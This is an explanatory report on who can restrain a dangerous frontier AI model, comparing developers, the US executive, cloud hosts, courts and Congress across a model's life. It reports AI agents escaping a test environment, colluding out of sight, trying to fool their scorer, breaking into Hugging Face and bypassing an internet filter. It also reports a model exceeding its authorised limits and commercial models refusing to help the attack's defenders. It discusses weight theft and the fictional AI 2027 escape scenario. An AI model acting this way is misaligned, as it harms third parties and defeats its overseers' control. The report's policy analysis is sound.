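# Who can restrain a dangerous AI model: relations between frontier AI developers and governments

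## What is at issue between AI developers and governments?

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They learn what a new model can do before anyone else does, and they choose who may use it and when. Governments are responsible for public safety and national security, and only they can legislate, prosecute, control exports and, at the extreme, nationalise a company and direct its work. The two sides have to deal with each other because the newest models are good enough at finding software flaws to worry the companies that built them, and because officials also fear that models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. In the United States, where most of the leading companies are, the government's testing centre examines models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies. Who could restrain a dangerous model is an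 open question, and the answer depends a good deal on where the model is and who has a copy.

### Developers, weights and the life of a model

A frontier developer, or "developer" for short, is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. *Who is Arvind Raman?* (Financial Express, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI among the companies that work with the US testing centre. China also has developers, such as Z.ai.

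An AI developer produces a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights, using an enormous amount of text and many practice tasks, until the model gives good answers. Nobody programs the model's abilities line by line, so the developer has to test the finished model to find out what it can do. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model or train it further, including training it to stop refusing requests.

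A model's life has up to five stages. During training, only the developer's staff have access to it. In internal deployment, the company uses the model for its own work, such as writing code or running experiments, before releasing it or without ever doing so. These two stages can overlap, because a developer may go on training a model that its staff already use. The public may not know about the model during these stages, though a few officials sometimes do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US testing centre, announced in May 2026, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

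In a restricted release, only chosen customers get access to a model. In 2026, Anthropic released Mythos, a model extremely good at finding critical software vulnerabilities, only to a group of American firms, according to *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. The newspaper describes Anthropic's announcement as a likely reason why the Trump administration, which had favoured leaving the industry alone, moved towards testing models before release.

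General release opens the model to the public, usually for a fee. The weights normally stay on computers that the developer owns or rents, and customers send requests and get answers. The developer can therefore still watch how people use the model, filter their requests, cut off a customer or withdraw the model.

The developer loses this control once the weights are outside the company, either because someone has stolen them or because the developer has published them, as Z.ai did with its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June 2026. Anyone with a copy can then run the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Many models never reach this stage, and some are only ever used inside the company. But a thief can take a model straight from internal deployment to this last stage.

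### The public bodies

Most of the U.S. government bodies that deal with AI developers belong to the executive branch, which consists of the president and the departments and agencies under him.

The Commerce Department controls exports of technology. It used that power in June 2026 to impose temporary restrictions affecting Anthropic after a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon, according to Financial Express. The department also contains NIST, which houses the testing centre. President Biden created the centre by executive order in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, as the government-technology site MeriTalk reported in *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in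 the autumn of 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". For now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

The centre has been renamed, but its remit is broadly similar. According to NIST's page on the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

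The Pentagon, or Department of Defense, buys AI and includes the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's code-breaking and electronic-eavesdropping service. Two White House offices help run the testing centre: the Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, under Sean Cairncross. Lutnick invited both men to co-manage it, according to a report by The Information carried by the Singapore broadcaster CNA (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). In October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force and put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of it (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026).

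Proposals for compulsory testing have to pass Congress, which writes the statutes and the budgets. The scheme in force at the end of 2026 rests on an executive order of 2 June, in which Trump told agencies to design a framework for developers to show certain models to the government for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise licensing, which would forbid a release until an authority had approved it. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November that would make a review by the NSA compulsory (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

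Two bodies outside the United States also appear repeatedly in this report. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. Its budget is about eight times the $10 million a year allocated to CAISSI, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The AI Office of the European Commission, the European Union's executive, supervises how developers of general-purpose models meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

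### A briefing in February 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a work of fiction published in April 2025, depicts how a developer and a government might deal with each other over a dangerous model. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, month by month. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. He and his colleagues wrote the story as a forecast, drawing on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They say their goal is predictive accuracy, but they hope the events do not happen. They also warn that their account of the years up to 2026 is much better grounded than what follows, which includes the scene relevant here, set in February 2027.

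By then OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2, which it uses mainly to speed up its own AI research. The company's safety team has found that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection. The team does not know whether it would do so. OpenBrain decides against a public release. Very few people know what Agent-2 can do. In a footnote, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors put the number at 200 people at OpenBrain and 50 government officials, plus several spies. Fifteen of the officials work in the White House, five at the AI Safety Institute, and ten each at the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

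OpenBrain then presents the model to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute. The company wants good relations with the executive branch, which is "basically the only actor that can stop them now". If OpenBrain kept quiet, the executive branch might find out anyway and be displeased.

The officials are most interested in Agent-2's hacking ability. It is a little worse at hacking than the best humans, but thousands of copies can work in parallel, and AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. One cabinet official brings up nationalisation, but others think it is premature. A staffer drafts a memo of the president's options, from business as usual to full nationalisation. The president's advisers, who are technology industry leaders, tell him that a takeover would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", so he puts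 off any major step. Instead, he adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract with the Defense Department, which any large customer could have asked for.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, Chinese agents steal the weights of an OpenBrain model from about 25 servers in under two hours. The file, which *AI 2027* estimates at roughly three terabytes, leaves the data centre in fragments. OpenBrain's leaders tell the White House, which puts military and intelligence personnel on the company's security team.

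Kokotajlo and his co-authors argue in a short footnote that only the executive can stop the company, because Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or too deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. They add that the White House can also benefit a company by cutting red tape, helping with security, overriding state legislation and perhaps even holding back competitors.

These are guesses about how institutions would behave, and the note cites no evidence for them. In the story, Congress still has the legal power to pass a statute and a judge still has the power to issue an order, but the authors expect that neither would act in time. Congress is also left out at least partly because the plot keeps Agent-2 secret. All 50 officials who know about it work for the executive.

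### Two claims about control

OpenBrain's reasoning includes the general claim that only the executive can stop the developer. Another claim, that only the developer can constrain the model, seems to put the power elsewhere. Constraining a model means keeping its dangerous abilities out of use. A developer can do that by withholding the model, choosing who gets it, training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its users or switching it off.

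The first argument for the second claim is that the developer possesses the model. It has the weights, controls the computers they run on and employs the people who know how the model was made. Even government testing depends on the developer's cooperation. NIST reported in May 2026 that developers frequently give CAISI models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, so that evaluators can examine the underlying capabilities thoroughly. Anthropic itself also decided to limit the release of Mythos.

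The claims are compatible because the first is about power over a company and the second is about power over software. A nuclear regulator can order a reactor to shut down, but the operators in the control room have to carry out the order. Suppose the president in *AI 2027* had chosen a harsher option and ordered OpenBrain to stop using Agent-2. The company's executives could hardly have defied him for long. But its engineers would still have had to find every running copy, close every account with access and lock away the weights, and officials would have struggled to do this without them.

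If both claims are true, every attempt to restrain a model goes through its developer, who acts either willingly or because the executive insists. The executive's knowledge is then very important, because a president cannot order a developer to restrain a model he does not know about. This is an example of what economists call information asymmetry, in which one party knows something relevant to another's decisions that the other cannot observe. The claims would also mean that nobody else can stop a developer that wants to press ahead if the executive lets it. OpenBrain and the president come close to this in February 2027, when the company continues its research and he settles for new contract terms.

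The word "only" is doubtful in both claims. Congress could change the first by passing a law that binds both developers and the president. The second holds while the developer has the sole copy of the weights, which does not last long in the story. After Agent-2 is stolen, the president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, the fictional Chinese company that now has it. The attacks do no serious immediate damage because China has cut its main computing site off from outside networks. OpenBrain cannot switch off the stolen copy, and the president has no authority over the people running it.

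## Is the developer the only one who can constrain a dangerous model?

To constrain a dangerous model, an actor needs four things. It has to know about the danger. It needs legal authority, which can come from owning the model, from a contract or from a statute. It needs the technical means to stop the model, or the power to give an order that someone with those means will obey. And it has to be willing to act, even though it will probably lose money or political support by doing so.

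Cloud hosts and chip suppliers also have some control over a model. Cloud hosts rent out the data centres where many developers train and run their models, and chip suppliers sell the processors inside them. The table compares these companies with the developer, the executive branch, the courts and Congress, under American law at the end of 2026. K stands for knowledge of the danger, A for legal authority and M for technical means. A capital letter means the actor largely has that attribute, a small letter means it has it partly or slowly, and a dash means it lacks it. Willingness has its own column because it depends more on what an actor stands to lose than on the stage.

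| Actor | Training | Internal deployment | Restricted release | General release | Copies outside the company | Willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | k A M | k A M | K A M | K A M | K – – | Strong after an accident, weaker when rivals press ahead |
| Cloud host | – a M | – a m | k a m | k a m | k a m | Weak, since it would lose a large customer |
| Chip supplier | – a m | – a – | k a – | k a – | k a – | Weak, for the same reason |
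| Executive branch | k a m | k a m | K a m | K a m | K a m | Changeable |
| Courts | – a m | – a m | k a m | k a m | k a – | Judges wait for someone to bring a case |
| Congress | – A m | – A m | k A m | k A m | k a – | No statute on compulsory testing so far |

These ratings are judgements, and for hosts, chip suppliers and courts they rest on reasoning about each actor's position rather than on recorded cases.

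The developer is the actor best able to constrain a dangerous model until copies leave the company. Even so, its knowledge of the model before release is limited, because its tests can miss a lot.

A cloud host can see that a customer has kept tens of thousands of chips busy for months, but not what the model on them can do. If the contract allows it, the host could cut the customer off. The customer would struggle to move a training run of that size elsewhere, though a finished model is much easier to move. A developer with its own data centres has no host. A chip supplier can refuse new orders, which would hamper future training runs, but the chips it has already delivered keep working.

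The executive has partial authority. It used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, but Trump's order of that month gave it no power to license releases. Its practical means are also limited, because it relies on the developer's engineers. A judge can quickly order a company to stop, but only after somebody who knows what the company is doing has brought a case. Congress has the widest authority, but it is badly placed to react to a particular model in time and better placed to write rules in advance.

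### Stopping training is easier than stopping use

Outsiders have their best chance of constraining a dangerous model while it is being trained. Peter Barnett explains why in *The Closing Window* (August 2026), a paper about how governments could become unable to restrain AI even if they had decided to do so. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Officials can find that many chips because they fill a large building and draw a great deal of electricity. Barnett adds that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Once the model is trained, a cluster of a few chips can run it, and nobody could search every server room in the world for a cluster that small.

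He therefore wants governments to be able to prevent dangerous models from being built. Under the regime he describes, governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing and track chips, while people could keep using existing models.

Deleting a dangerous model after training it would not solve the problem, because other countries could not check the developer's claim that it had deleted every copy. During training, the developer puts many copies of the weights on different chips and saves numerous intermediate versions, called checkpoints. The weights of the best openly published models take up only about a terabyte, so a copy is easy to hide. Tamper-proof records of the training run would help, but someone might still extract the weights by measuring the hardware's physical behaviour. This would be easier for the developer than for any outsider, because the developer has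 the machines. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the option of restraint and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse. Three concern models: a developer creates a catastrophically dangerous one, its weights get out, or somebody releases one that can acquire computers and copy itself without human help. The other two concern know-how, which researchers can't be made to forget. They may keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, or they may find a new approach, such as letting a model work much longer on each problem, that makes limits on training useless. He is more hopeful about several political obstacles, and rates the companies' lobbying power and states' refusal to accept inspections as reversible.

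Better training methods would also reduce the advantage of acting during training. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training runs lasted as long and chips were no faster, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years at the low rate, or about 28 in two years at the high rate.

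Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt to the development of more capable AI. His chip numbers do not depend on that view, since he takes them from other researchers. His definition of "catastrophically dangerous" is more open to challenge. It covers any model that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to build such a model, or be modified to do either. Barnett treats existing models as outside this definition. Yet Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers across the industry were already starting to use AI to build the next generation of AI. If that help is substantial, Barnett's irreversible step has already happened, and a ban on further training would come too late to prevent it.

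Barnett may also overstate how much it matters that a finished model needs only a few chips to run. A few chips can run only a limited number of copies at once, and some kinds of harm need many. Keeping a stolen model out of large data centres could therefore limit the damage, even though the thief could still use it. Barnett concedes that if a model becomes dangerous only when it works on a problem for a very long time, then perhaps only large clusters can make it dangerous.

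Finally, Barnett's standard of proof is the one rival states would demand of each other. A president who wants an American company to stop using a model could accept weaker proof. Inspectors could visit, executives could testify under oath and prosecutors could charge anyone who lied. None of this would prove that no copy survived, but it might be enough to keep the model out of use. Barnett says his measures are less useful to governments that would accept much lower assurance. His argument is therefore strongest for agreements between countries and for weights that have already escaped, and weaker for a developer under its own government's jurisdiction.

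### The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, during a test that OpenAI was running on its own premises. The model mainly responsible was for internal use only, so OpenAI should have had the firmest control over it at this stage.

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, with each copy using software tools to work through a long task by itself, and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents escaped from their closed environment onto the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part.

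Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to carry out. Many had been stuck on impossible tasks, and they were mainly looking for clues about how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

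Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its staff removed the intruder, closed the flaws that had let it in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. On 16 July they published an account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then they knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they ran on.

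When the staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack, the models unexpectedly refused, because the developers' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. These restrictions hindered the victim, so the staff instead analysed the attack with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines from published weights that no developer can recall.

As The Decoder pointed out, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were involved in the break-in. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alarm alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research network, where agents were gaining administrator access. While investigating on 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during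 its own response. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were involved.

Once OpenAI knew, it could do things that no outsider could. On 20 July it stopped the tests, deleted administrator accounts that the agents had created and cut off much of their network access. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of models and locked away the weights. Two days later the company stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and of models derived from it. But on 29 July, nine days after the tests stopped, OpenAI's own staff found another checkpoint from the same family still in use and shut it down. An outside inspector would presumably have needed longer to find it, which supports Barnett's point about copies.

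OpenAI could have acted earlier. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal software server. They took the server offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders of that response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

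It is unclear whether anyone's intervention ended the worst of the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of every coordinator the researchers had identified. The agents had also found little that would help them fool the scorer. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, a week before OpenAI's alarm.

Most of the evidence about who contained what comes from the two companies themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their remit did not include OpenAI's own response. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, but the investigators, who took no payment, said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

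On this evidence, only OpenAI could have switched the model off in July, but for over a week it did not know that it needed to. Hugging Face had no control over the model, but it protected itself without OpenAI's help and without knowing whose model was attacking it. The executive had no chance to order OpenAI to stop the attack, because nobody in government or at OpenAI yet knew that the agents were OpenAI's.

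### How far developers have restrained themselves

A developer that knows about a danger still has to choose to stop. OpenAI did so several times after the attack. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, which is training through practice tasks and rewards, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

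The company explained its reasons in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It called the attack a "warning shot" and said monitoring and security had to stay ahead of the models' growing abilities, which might mean slowing that growth.

Another pause followed in September, after an agent in a training run got round an internet filter on the 20th and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. The Press Trust of India reported this in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI told the agency it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional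 safeguards.

OpenAI also shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision, and Reuters relayed the story in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

Anthropic's record is more mixed. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's own set of rules on the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. In earlier versions, the company pledged to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate, whatever competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

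Nine months later Anthropic did slow down by itself. It moved the start of pretraining, the long first phase of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 so that it could protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment (getting it to behave as its developers intend). Smaller research projects continued. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and would postpone the training again if it was still dissatisfied in January.

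Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between finishing training a model that advances the frontier and using that model for research into making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Amodei said the delay could grow over time.

Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see when training starts. Anthropic kept selling new models in the meantime, and it announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading. But it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even this critic believes the company postponed something.

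Amodei goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks the company would recognise that moment and stop. Anthropic had weakened a similar written promise in February.

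### Why a lone pause is costly

Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose that two developers must each choose to slow down or press on, and score each outcome by how good it is for the company. If both slow down, they keep their relative positions and run less risk, so each scores 3. If both press on, each scores 1. If only one slows down, it scores 0 and its rival scores 4. A company does better by pressing on whatever its rival does, scoring 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down and 1 instead of 0 if the rival presses on. Both therefore press on and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had slowed down.

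The scores are invented, but the companies' leads are short in reality. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a news article, quotes Amodei as calling Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose about half its lead in six weeks, and most of the rest in a second such pause. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei also said in October that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back from February to June.

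A pause by one developer may also do little for safety. If a rival trains an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the public faces the danger anyway, perhaps from a less careful company. This is the best argument for the change Anthropic made in February. A pledge to stop regardless of competitors could take the more careful developer out of the race while the others continue. But if every company reasons this way, none will stop when the race is close, which is when they will be most tempted to neglect safety.

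Real developers differ from the two in the example because an accident can hurt the company that causes it. In July, OpenAI's agents were breaking into the company's own network, and it had reason to stop them whatever Anthropic or Google did. A company has a weaker incentive to pause when the harm would fall mostly on other people, as it would if a customer used a model to help make a biological weapon. OpenAI's pauses are good evidence that developers will stop when they lose control of their own models, but weaker evidence that they will hold back a profitable model that endangers only outsiders. Anthropic's handling of Mythos is better evidence on that point, because the worry was that customers would misuse the model's hacking ability.

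Many employees doubt that their companies can slow down alone. In July, 1,224 people at frontier developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (reproduced in part in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and they asked the American government to support work on ways for everyone to slow down together. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that they wanted the option of slowing down later rather than a pause.

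Amodei took up the phrase in his September essay and argued that the slowdown should begin now. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have been far more dangerous if they had been more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

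He thinks a delay in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

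His plan has three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators so that rivals could trust one another's promises. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, including China. He argues that if everyone slowed down together, companies would get time for safety work without losing their commercial position. In the example, he wants to move both companies from 1 to 3.

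Companies cannot easily coordinate by themselves. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, and competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, sets out four ways to organise a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree with one another to pause under certain conditions. They could also hire a common auditor and all pause if any one company's model failed its tests. Finally, the law could require each developer to test its models and pause if it found dangerous abilities, which is the only one of the four options that would bind a developer that refused to join.

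The political scientist Dave Karpf asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. A limit that binds everyone tends to preserve the leader's position, which gives the leader a motive to propose one. But Altman, whose company is Anthropic's main rival, agreed that the industry needed to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, so the leader's self-interest cannot be the whole explanation.

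In the autumn of 2026, the developers were asking for a restraint that President Trump did not want to impose. He rejected the slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's newsletter post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. *AI 2027* describes the reverse situation, in which the developer OpenBrain worries that the executive branch will stop it.

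### The two claims, stage by stage

Others besides the developer can constrain a model during training. A cloud host could switch off the chips, executive branch officials could find a large training run and order it to stop, and Congress could set limits before the run begins. Everyone outside the company is hampered at this stage because they have little idea what the model will be able to do, and even the developer does not fully know.

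The developer comes closest to being the only one who can constrain a model during internal deployment. The model is secret, it needs few chips, and outsiders depend on the company to find every copy. But OpenAI did not notice the danger quickly in July, even though it was the only one able to act. The claim about the executive is also most plausible here, because a few officials may know about a model that judges and most members of Congress have never heard of. Still, a law passed in advance could bind the developer at this stage, and an employee or a victim could go to court.

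In a restricted release, the developer keeps the power to shut the model off, but more people can see the danger. Customers and government testers can warn others about it, and the executive branch can pressure the company. Customers can also use the model to fix flaws in their own software before attackers find them.

After a general release, the developer can still withdraw the model faster than anyone else. The claim about the executive is weakest at this stage. The model's abilities are public, so people it harms can sue and Congress can hold hearings and legislate, though either may take too long to avert the danger.

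Both claims fail once copies are outside the company, because the developer cannot control those copies, even if ordered to. The police may be able to stop a small group from passing on a stolen copy, but they could not be sure they had found every one, and no American authority can order a foreign government to delete its copy. The remaining option is to protect the model's possible targets, as Hugging Face's staff did in July without knowing whose model they were defending against.

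## What do developers know that officials do not?

Officials usually know least about a model while its developer is using it only inside the company, which is also when the developer has the most control over it. They may not know what a new model can do unless the developer lets them test it.

Officials also struggle to find out how much a developer uses its own model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites a statement by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code, but he volunteered that figure. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request. They may also let a model read the company's private code, run programs on its servers or start training runs, none of which a customer could do.

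Companies can also keep failed safety tests and incidents to themselves. The public learned of GPT-6.1 Astra's failed tests from a newspaper, and of OpenAI's warning signs in May only after the Hugging Face attack. A company that discovers a security breach may keep quiet to protect its reputation, or to avoid showing other attackers which weakness worked. It also has reason to keep its plans for the next model secret, because when training will start and how many chips it will take are among the things rivals most want to know.

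Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Developers spend heavily on their models and on methods of training and testing them, and Kwon and Casper accept that information given to a regulator could leak to competitors, become public under transparency laws or be stolen by hackers. They add that other high-risk industries have found ways for regulators to check confidential information without publishing it. Developers also have a less respectable motive for secrecy, since bad news may drive away customers or lead to regulation.

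### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists distinguish hidden information, which only one side knows, from hidden action, which the other side cannot observe. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI had evidence that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, and the public did not. This was hidden information, which OpenAI could have shared in a phone call. An example of hidden action was how carefully OpenAI's staff had responded to an alarm on 27 June. Officials could have judged this only by watching the staff at work or reading the records afterwards.

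Results are an unreliable guide to hidden action. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) considers an employer who can see a venture's profit but not the manager's effort. Suppose profit is the sum of luck, which is either 0 or 1, and effort, which ranges from 0 to 0.9. A profit of 1.0 can come only from good luck and no effort, while a profit of 0.1 means bad luck and some effort. The employer should sometimes pay more for the lower profit, because rewarding higher profits makes sense only when they are evidence of greater effort.

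The same difficulty arises with AI safety. A year without a known theft of model weights may mean a developer has excellent security or was lucky. A low number of reported incidents is even harder to interpret, because a company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that hardly monitors them. If officials punished developers according to the number of incidents they reported, developers would have a reason to monitor less.

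### Why a model inside the company is harder to see

Outsiders can learn about a product on the market whether or not its maker wants them to, because customers complain about it, independent researchers test it, journalists write about it and rivals study it. Kwon and Casper argue that none of this happens with a model used only inside a company. Regulators learn that such a model exists, what it can do and what the company uses it for only if the company decides to tell them.

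This lack of information can prevent a regulator from starting an investigation. Normally, officials establish that an activity falls under their authority, demand information and then check whether the company has followed the rules. To establish authority over an internal model, they may need to know how much computing went into training it, what it can do and how staff use it, but they cannot demand those facts until they have established that authority. Kwon and Casper point to a 2025 federal bill that would let the Energy Department request code, training data and weights. Officials would still have to know which company to ask. California and New York have passed reporting laws that narrow this gap in what officials know.

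Internal models also change more often. A company that sells a model has reason to keep each version stable, because its customers build their own software around it. Staff can retrain an internal model every day, connect it to new tools or make several variants of it. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a model in January and then keeps adjusting it throughout February. By March its abilities may be quite different, although no single change seemed important enough to report. There may also be no clear moment of deployment, because researchers try the model out, then use it for a few jobs, and eventually the company depends on it.

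In other dangerous industries, officials can see what is happening before a product reaches the public. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit their trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins. Officials would have particular reason to want the same view of AI development. Developers use internal models to help build the next ones, so a decision that outsiders cannot see today may determine what a company releases next year, and how soon.

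Kwon and Casper examined the text of laws and bills, so their paper is better evidence of what officials can demand than of what officials know. Voluntary testing gives officials some knowledge that no statute requires. The paper also slightly overstates how little outsiders can see of internal models. The Hugging Face attack made one highly visible, though the victim could not tell whose model it was.

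The signals from a public product are also limited. Customers use a version with safeguards, so they may never see the model's most dangerous abilities. They are much more likely to notice that a chatbot gives bad legal advice than that it could help make a biological weapon. Release makes a model easier to observe, but officials would still need tests for particular dangers.

### Why silence should be informative

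A regulator might hope to learn something from a developer's silence. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the idea with a seller of boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and buyers know the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or be vague, but cannot lie. If he says only that there are at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they assume the box is empty. He therefore does best to state the number.

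The same reasoning applies to danger. Suppose four developers each have one model, with danger scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Officials know that each developer knows its own score and can prove it. If all four stay silent, officials assume the average, 2.5, for each. The developer with a score of 1 therefore gains by revealing it. The other three now average 3, so the developer with a 2 also does better by reporting. That leaves an average of 3.5, so the developer with a 3 reports too. Officials can then infer that the remaining developer has the most dangerous model, even if it stays silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

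Milgrom reached a similar result in the same year, and mentioned a regulated firm dealing with its regulator as one example. With what he calls "extreme skepticism", the decision-maker assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the other side discloses everything. If developers and officials behaved like this, a law against lying would leave little need for a separate law requiring developers to report.

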